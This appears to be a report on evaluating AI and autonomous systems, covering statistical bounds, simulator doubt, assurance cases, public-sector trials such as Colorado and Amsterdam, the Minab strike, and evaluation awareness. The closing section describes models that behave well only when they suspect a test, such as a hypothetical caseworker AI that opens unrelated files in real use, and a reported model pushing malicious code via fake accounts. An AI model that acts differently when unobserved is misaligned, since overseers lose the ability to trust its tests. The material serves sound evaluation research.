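Testers can correct a simulated failure rate with live trials only if there are failures to count. A system close to deployment may never fail, even in millions of simulated runs. Its estimated failure rate would then be zero, which is hardly credible, so testers calculate an upper bound on the rate instead.

### The rule of three

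Suppose that a system fails in a share p of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n simulated runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. That is about one in 1,000 after 3,000 clean runs and about one in a million after three million. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing those runs without a failure. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence, or about 4.7 at 95% confidence if one of the runs fails.

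The rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout, that the computer samples scenarios at random in proportion to how often they really occur, and that the pass/fail check catches every failure. Even if all this holds, three million runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulated world.

### Doubt about the simulator

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a hazard, such as a type of glare, which makes the system fail once in 1,000 real uses. The expected real failure rate is then at least:

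0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The expected real failure rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the rule-of-three bound from three million clean runs. More runs do not reduce this rate, because the simulation would show no failures whether or not the glare exists in reality. Ten billion clean runs would lower the bound to about one in three billion, but the expected real rate would still be at least one in 100,000.

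The expected rate averages two very different outcomes. If an agency uses the system a million times, there is a 99% chance that glare causes no failures and a 1% chance that it causes about 1,000. An agency that needs only 95% confidence in its limit might accept that 1% chance, but it probably should not if each failure could kill someone.

Live trials can reduce the doubt. If the glare hazard existed, the chance of 3,000 live uses without a failure would be about 5%. A trial of that size without failures would therefore lower the probability of the hazard from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected failure rate from glare to about one in two million. These figures hold only if the live trials include glare as often as real use does.

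The 1% and the one in 1,000 are both judgements, and perhaps nobody knows how badly the system would fail if the simulator were wrong. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest the cautious assumption that the system always fails when an assumption behind the evidence is false. With 1% doubt about the simulator, the estimated failure rate could then never fall below 1%.

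### Why a million runs can count as one piece of evidence

Each simulated run uses new random numbers, so the runs are independent within the simulation. They are not independent evidence about the real world, however, because they all use the same physics, 3D models and list of hazards. Similarly, weighing a parcel a million times on a scale that reads 10% low gives a very precise average that is still 10% too low.

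A second simulator helps if its developers make different mistakes from the first team's. If two simulators each have an independent 1% chance of omitting a hazard, the chance that both omit it is one in 10,000. But some hazards are easier to overlook than others. Suppose that 90% of hazards are so well known that every team includes them, and that each team has a 10% chance of overlooking any of the rest. Each simulator still omits 1% of hazards on average, but both omit the same hazard one time in 1,000, ten times as often as if their omissions were independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in software, where programs that separate teams wrote for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

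### The case that testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers debated this question about aircraft software long before machine learning became common. The software was often required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

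In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, the average time to the first failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the total test time almost twelvefold made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Butler and Finelli estimated by extrapolating from six other programs that reaching the last necessary repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

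Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record says about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ clean hours, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, unless the tester already had strong reasons to trust the system.

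*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies similar reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the car's death rate were 20% lower, showing that it is safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse, and the fleet could drive that far in two months.

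The robotaxi company Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, almost as far as the first figure, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer there. However, Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no fatal crashes, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) adds that Waymo still lacks the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately.

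Waymo also collected this evidence after deployment. RAND estimated that another of its tests would take 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles required. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called that figure silly, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a fleet of that size would already have permission to operate. It is harder to determine what a regulator can know before giving that permission.

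### Accelerated testing and prior confidence

Accelerated testing reduces the number of clean runs needed for a given bound. If a detector can fail only in dense fog, which occurs in 0.1% of operations, 3,000 clean runs in fog put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on its failure rate in fog and one in a million on its overall rate. Ordinary random sampling would need three million clean runs for the same overall bound. This reduction depends on the assumptions that the detector never fails outside fog, that fog is no more common than the records suggest, and that the simulated fog is realistic.

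Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated tests can demonstrate very low failure rates for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month in real use and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. However, someone would have to check about 14 million answers, and few systems that control vehicles or weapons are so slow. A follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), notes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is therefore no longer the number of runs but whether the test software and its pass/fail check can be trusted.

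Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the amount of testing in another way, by using confidence that testers had before the test began. They don't have to say how likely every possible failure rate is. They state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure the system meets an engineering goal. The method then makes the worst possible assumption about the other 10%. For a clean test, this is a failure rate barely above the acceptable limit, since such a system is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately:

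n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the failure rate set as the engineering goal and p is the limit that testers want to prove. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses RAND's death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. With 90% prior confidence, a car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, but with 10% it needs 476 million.

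The result therefore depends heavily on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come partly from a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also allow simulation to contribute, but any doubt about the simulator must then lower the 90%. High prior confidence in the learned parts is hard to justify. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that the effects of noisy or corrupted data on many AI models are poorly understood, and that the models often fail in unexpected ways.

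Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to move to another. If testers are certain that the car will be at least as safe in the second city, it needs no more testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million clean miles there, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

A simulator and the real world are in some ways like the two cities, where more clean miles in the first can lower confidence in the car's safety in the second. With 99% confidence that the second city is no worse, the study's formula guarantees about 98.8% confidence in the car's safety there after a billion clean miles in the first, but only about 77% after 30 billion. A car that only just met the engineering goal would have caused about three deaths over 30 billion miles. A clean record over that distance therefore suggests that the first city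 is exceptionally easy, and the formula uses the worst case for the second. An agency should be similarly suspicious of a simulator in which nothing goes wrong.

### Should a clean simulation count towards approval?

The best argument for simulation is that agencies often have no other way to examine the rare and dangerous events that matter most. An agency that rejected simulation would have to rely on perhaps a few thousand live trials, hardly any of them dangerous. Even if none of those trials failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 1,000. Kalra and Paddock, whose figures sceptics often cite, recommend simulation and accelerated testing because test driving alone takes too long, but they add that uncertainty will remain even with these methods.

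Sceptics worry about how people use the result. "No failures in three million runs" sounds like a measurement of the real system, and an official can easily compare the resulting figure of one in a million with a legal requirement, even though that figure doesn't include the doubt about the simulator. Developers have also usually repaired the system until the simulator stopped finding failures. The final clean runs may partly show that the system has adapted to this simulator, especially if the developers reused the same scenarios.

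An agency can accept both arguments if it treats the runs without failures as evidence about the hazards in the simulation. For those hazards, three million runs may be far better evidence than any live trial. The bound is misleading if the agency presents it as the failure rate in real use, which needs evidence from outside the simulator.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and states the evidence and assumptions behind each, so that a reviewer can challenge them separately. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems, alongside extensive simulation and live testing.

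Suppose an army wants to claim that a driverless supply truck will hit a person on less than one in a million trips around a base. A simplified case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | What simulation adds |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | Accident records, site visits, interviews with drivers | Very little, because it contains only the hazards that someone included |
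| The truck detects people in every listed condition | Live trials | Finds weak conditions and can make the live estimate more precise |
| The truck stops in time after detecting someone | Braking tests on a track | Most of the evidence, by covering thousands of speeds and distances |
| Each condition is as common as the case assumes | Weather and traffic records | Nothing |
| A separate emergency stop works when the main software fails | Inspection and tests of the device | Finds situations in which both might fail |

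If the army is 99% confident in each of the five steps, it can be at least 95% confident that all of them hold, since the doubts add up to at most 5%. Another million simulated braking runs might remove the remaining doubt about the third step, but they wouldn't reduce the doubt about the first.

The emergency stop can make the main claim much easier to support. Suppose the main software endangers someone on one in 1,000 trips and the emergency stop fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are unrelated, the truck hits someone on one in a million trips. By the rule of three, testers could check each part with about 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of testing the whole truck three million times. But if dust blinds the sensors of both, the stop might fail one time in ten when the main software has failed, which would raise the collision rate to one in 10,000 trips.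 Testers therefore also need evidence that the two parts do not share a weakness.

An assurance case also has to state where its claim applies. Before releasing a version, Waymo argues in a safety case that it is safe enough, and later checks that claim against crash data from the road. Its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides in several cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. No amount of driving on city streets could have established whether the cars could handle construction sites on freeways. Similarly, an army that wanted to send its truck onto public roads would have to review the list of hazards, the detection tests and the traffic records again.

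## What do tests miss about staff, claimants and institutions?

In many public services, an AI system's output goes to an official who can accept, edit or ignore it. If a model drafts answers for benefits staff, the share of wrong answers that reach claimants is:

final error rate = model's error rate × share of its errors that staff miss + (1 − model's error rate) × share of its right answers that staff spoil

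Suppose that 10% of a model's drafts are wrong, and that staff miss 20% of the errors and spoil 1% of the right answers. Then 2.9% of the final answers are wrong. A newer model gets 5% of its drafts wrong, but staff come to trust it and miss 70% of its errors, so the final error rate rises to about 4.5%. A test of the models alone, such as Public Benefits Bench, would correctly rank the newer model first, even though claimants would get more wrong answers. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that there is still little evidence on how deployed systems behave inside public organisations.

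### The Colorado unemployment trial

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator decides whether they lost their job through no fault of their own. If the worker and the employer disagree, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they developed with the state and the US Department of Labor to draft these questions. One language model suggested topics, the adjudicator chose among them, and a second model wrote questions that the adjudicator could edit.

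The trial used real historical claims in a staged workflow, so no claimant or employer received the new questions. The researchers drew 200 claims from 94,279 cases that began with a worker quitting. They gave each claim to four of eight adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator used the tool in alternate weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without it. The trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

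Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included a draft by the model alone, or the questions an adjudicator had sent when the claim was live. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

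| Comparison | Result | Sample | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone and historical questions | Reviewers preferred the model's 54% to 31% | 90 comparisons | 0.1 |
| Unaided adjudicators and historical questions | Reviewers preferred the adjudicators' 56% to 26% | 105 comparisons | 0.001 |
| Adjudicators with and without the tool | No clear difference in quality | 750 comparisons | 0.37 |
| Drafting time with and without the tool | 4 seconds less with the tool | 788 drafts | 0.8 |

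Without the tool, the eight adjudicators outperformed the state's historical questions by an even wider margin than the model did, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the tool. A comparison with only the state's past work would have made the tool look like a clear improvement, and all eight adjudicators called it useful. The model's lead over the historical questions is also uncertain. Magesh and colleagues describe it as significant, but its p-value of 0.1 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

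They offer three explanations for the strong results without the tool:

- The eight adjudicators, whom the agency chose, may have been more expert than average.
- They had no backlog to clear, and the trial software showed them all the relevant facts together.
- They may have taken more care because they were in a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

The trial cannot separate these explanations, although they would lead to different decisions. If the adjudicators were unusually expert, the tool might still help an office of new staff. If the clearer display made the difference, the state could improve its software without buying AI. An improvement due to the Hawthorne effect would probably disappear after the study.

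Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to improve quality in ordinary conditions, especially during a backlog, but they did not test it in those conditions. They found little sign that adjudicators trusted the tool too much or too little. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded nearly all of it only 1% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. In a backlog, staff would have less time to edit the drafts.

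Editing also explains why the tool saved so little time. It sped up claims that were already quick, but on complex claims the adjudicators lost the time they had saved because they had to correct the draft. The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3. The extra questions might spare claimants a second round or discourage them from replying, and a trial on closed claims could not show which.

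The tool may have made the adjudicators' work more consistent, which matters because a claimant's benefits shouldn't depend on who handles the claim. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics. When nobody had the tool, reviewers strongly preferred the other adjudicators' drafts to those by these two, but the preference disappeared when the two used it. However, this evidence comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would test the idea properly.

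Staff can also stop using a tool. Nava, which developed a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, but that its use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in real work. If caseworkers consult a chatbot on only a quarter of their questions, clients will get roughly a quarter of the benefit measured in the trial, unless the caseworkers choose the questions where it helps most.

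### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Errors do more harm when a system casts suspicion on people. In 2013 Michigan introduced a model to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000, according to Magesh and colleagues. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, puts the number at 40,000.

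Amsterdam tried to avoid such a scandal by testing its model first. Smart Check gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged high-scoring applications for investigation. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a problem in a larger share of cases.

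The city first ran Smart Check on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

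To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to the rest. It did the reverse for applications that didn't deserve investigation. Most of the bias by nationality disappeared, and in an internal test the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, that Smart Check assessed applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally.

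Neither advantage held up in live use. In a mid-2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

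The model probably produced too many flags because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. For example, a model might flag 80% of applications with a problem and 20% of those without one. If half of 1,000 applications had a problem, it would flag 500, and 80% of those flags would be correct. If only 7% had a problem, it would flag 242, and about 23% of those flags would be correct. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score that triggered an investigation.

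The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city admitted that deciding what deserved investigation was partly subjective, so investigators may have judged live applications differently from old ones. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be about 2.1.

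The city could probably have found one problem without a pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting increased the difference. The city hadn't checked for this. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, warns that reweighting can harm some groups without affecting overall accuracy or the usual measures of equal treatment. It recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after it is applied.

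Team members wanted about 12 more months to improve Smart Check, but they could not be certain that it did not discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that process biased too.

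Accounts differ on whether the pilot had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel with Smart Check, but Lighthouse Reports says Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare Smart Check only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

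Tests on submitted applications also cannot show how people will react to the system. Applicants may change an answer if they learn that it raises their risk score, and others may not apply at all because they fear an investigation. This fear was plausible, since the city's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check from the start.

### Old data and new workloads

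A model that passes its tests and that staff trust can still become less useful when conditions change. In Switzerland, a tool called GeoMatch recommends which of the 26 cantons would give a refugee the best chance of finding work. All published estimates of the benefits of such tools had come from backtests, in which researchers apply a model to past placements. Backtests cannot fully account for how staff respond or how the labour market changes.

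*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases from 2020 to 2023. About half received GeoMatch's recommendation, and the rest received one that imitated the existing procedure. Both groups had the same quota of places in each canton, so GeoMatch could not do better just by sending more people to cantons with more jobs. Over three years, it raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the overall gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

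Bansak and colleagues detected no effect for refugees placed in 2020 or 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The model had predicted gains in both periods. They think its pre-pandemic data were a poor guide to the labour market during the pandemic. They retrained the model about every three months, but the full outcome of a placement takes three years to observe. They hadn't planned the comparison between periods, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

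Placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations, but they did not know which ones came from GeoMatch. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the trial did not test whether officers would trust advice they knew came from an algorithm.

AI can also change the work it leaves to people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Less-skilled sales staff then took longer because the remaining customers were harder to deal with. The same could happen in a benefits office. If 70 of every 100 calls took five minutes each and the other 30 took 20 minutes each, staff would need 950 minutes to handle them all. If a chatbot took over the 70 easy calls, staff would still need 600 minutes for the rest. A manager who cut staff time by 70% to match the drop in calls would leave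 them only 285 minutes.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility when the article appeared in September.

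The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). It had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Public information about the causes therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials. A UN-backed mission has published a report that found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

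The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring military base by about 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets within a day left little time for checks. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

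Planners used Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps prepare target lists. The officials said some planners relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether Claude had any role in choosing the school. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know either.

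If the officials' account is correct, a test of the software alone could have covered only part of what went wrong:

| Alleged fault | Test that could have exercised it |
|---|---|
| Outdated classification of the site | Give the software an old record and a newer image that contradicts it |
| Warning in a separate system | Plant a warning in one database and check whether it reaches the planners |
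| Staff expected the software to find old data | Have staff review targets with planted errors that the software does not flag |
| Too little time to check targets | Repeat that exercise with as many targets and as little time as in a real operation |
| No review by a civilian-harm team | Run the exercise with and without the team and compare how many errors remain |

Only the first of these is a test of the software alone. Testers might still have left it out, because they usually derive tests from written requirements, and Palantir says it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can help with such checks, but it doesn't show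 that the new functions would have caught the error at Minab.

The last test could measure the value of a civilian-harm review, but an agency could still cut the review team afterwards. An agency therefore needs to repeat its tests when it changes staffing or procedures, even if the software stays the same.

### Testing with staff and releasing in stages

A rehearsal has to match the volume of real work as well as its content. If 20 reviewers have ten hours to check 1,000 targets, they can spend 12 minutes on each. In a test with 50 targets and the same ten hours, they would have four hours for each and might catch errors they would miss in a real operation.

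Testers can plant outdated records among the normal ones to measure how many errors reviewers catch. They should plant only a few and not tell reviewers how many, because people look harder when they expect many errors. With so few planted errors, one rehearsal can give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. If they catch all 20 planted errors, the upper bound on the share they would miss is still about 14% at 95% confidence.

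For a tool like Colorado's, a trial with three groups could separate the effect of the model from that of the display. One group would keep the existing software, another would get the new display without the model, and the third would get both. If all three worked on live claims with their usual backlog, the agency could also count appeals and measure how long claimants waited. The Hawthorne effect might still improve everyone's work, but it would largely cancel out if it affected all three groups equally.

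Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing such tools gradually and continuing to evaluate them. An agency can first run the system on live cases without showing anyone its output. This tests the system on current data without affecting the public, but does not show how staff will use the tool. The agency can then give it to a randomly chosen group of staff while the others work as before.

The online retailer Alibaba tested an AI customer-service system in an experiment with 647 randomly selected workers, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). The company recorded two weeks of ordinary work, then gave the system to the treatment group for 17 days. It extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended. A public agency should allow time to analyse the results before doing this, because there is no comparison group once everyone has the tool.

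Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm the agency is worried about. Suppose a tool raises the share of applicants who face a needless investigation from 5% to 8%. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which the agency could easily mistake for chance. With 1,000 in each group, it would be about 2.7. The agency should also decide in advance what result would make it stop, since managers who have spent years on a project may be reluctant to end it.

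A staged release can still miss rare disasters, because the early stages may have too few cases to include one. Armed forces can't experiment with real strikes, so they have to rely on exercises and on comparing the software's recommendations with decisions people make independently.

Staged releases take time, but agencies are under pressure to adopt new models quickly. Kane and Chaudhry criticise a Pentagon strategy that requires the department to deploy the most advanced models within 30 days of release. They warn that shortening evaluation could leave staff with tools whose weaknesses nobody has studied. A month might be enough for a rehearsal with planted errors, but the Colorado trial took at least five weeks, and the Swiss researchers had to follow each refugee for three years. An agency that replaces its model every few months could keep a control group throughout and repeat the shorter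 tests for each new version.

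## Can language models tell simulated scenarios from real ones, and why does it matter?

The Colorado adjudicators may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. A language model can also behave differently if something in the scenario reveals that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it may be in a test. It makes a passed test weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

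Suppose an agency gives an AI caseworker 500 invented claims to see whether it opens the files of people who have nothing to do with the claim. The model never does this when it suspects a test, but does it in 4% of cases when it takes the claim to be real. If it suspects a test in 96% of the invented claims and 5% of real ones, the failure rates are:

in the test: 0.04 × 4% = 0.16%

in real use: 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%

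The real rate is about 24 times higher, and the test has a 45% chance of finding no failures at all.

A failure is still worth investigating if the model suspected a test, because it did the wrong thing anyway. Rankings of models are less reliable, because a model that is better at spotting tests can look better behaved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests, and that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Awareness can also make a model look worse, for example if it launches missiles in a wargame because it recognises that the scenario is a game.

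### Stating a suspicion, detecting a test and acting differently

Researchers separately measure whether a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, whether the model can distinguish tests from real use, and whether its behavior changes as a result. A high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the others.

In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the pre-release testing results that AISI published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure does not measure any change in behaviour. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because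 a model that raised the possibility in every conversation would score just as high.

Testers therefore need the same measurement from real use for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two for a language model called Beam, using a second model to find statements by Beam that it was being tested. Beam made these statements about as often in its safety tests as in real use, except in tests where a user tries to talk the model out of its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes said that the user was trying to do this, which may also be a useful habit outside tests.

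*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so stated suspicion is only a lower bound on awareness. To measure recognition itself, researchers show a model a mix of test and real transcripts and ask which are which. They often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. In an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI acted as an agent.

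Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on these signals in six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two, but not that they use it, since the classifier may have picked up differences in writing style.

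There is less evidence about how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic does not report the size or direction of the effect, so a reader cannot tell whether the model would have behaved worse without the awareness.

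An agency could check whether signs of a test change an AI caseworker's behavior by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs and once without them. If the AI caseworker opened unrelated files in 1 of 500 runs with the signs and 15 of 500 without them, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors. If the agency cannot make a convincing version without the signs, it may not get a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested too often.

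### Artificial scenarios and scenarios from real usage

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared traditional tests with scenarios built from real conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. To build each scenario, the researchers removed identifying details from a conversation and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The model under test then wrote the next reply. The user's messages were therefore real, including their typing errors and odd requests.

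The researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements about being tested and for reasoning about how its work would be overseen.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
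| Model states that it is being tested | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In tests of ability, such as maths and programming problems, the monitors found no statements about an alignment test, yet the detector correctly classified nearly every transcript as a test. But the detector had the whole transcript and a direct question, so its success doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 identified the tests while working on them.

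For the scenarios built from real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The comparison does not isolate the effect of realism, because the traditional tests also covered different subjects. Some were designed to tempt the model into cheating or deceiving, which few ChatGPT users do.

The team also used the rebuilt conversations to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked the forecasts against real use after release. Where a rate had changed by at least half, the predicted direction was correct 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the team could compare methods, the figure was 92%, against 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous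 model worked about as well overall, and the worst forecast was 21 times too low.

An agency launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to rebuild. When Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection of older chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Real conversations also contain few of the rare situations a stress test is meant to cover. Testers still have to write those scenarios themselves, so they need to know what makes a scenario look artificial.

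### What gives an artificial scenario away

The detector in the OpenAI study relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It made similar mistakes with real conversations, many of which involved school assignments or people trying out the model. Scenarios for public services are likely to have other signs as well:

- **Tidy records.** Real case files have missing dates, duplicate entries and notes that contradict each other. A file with every field complete and only the facts needed for the decision resembles an exam question.
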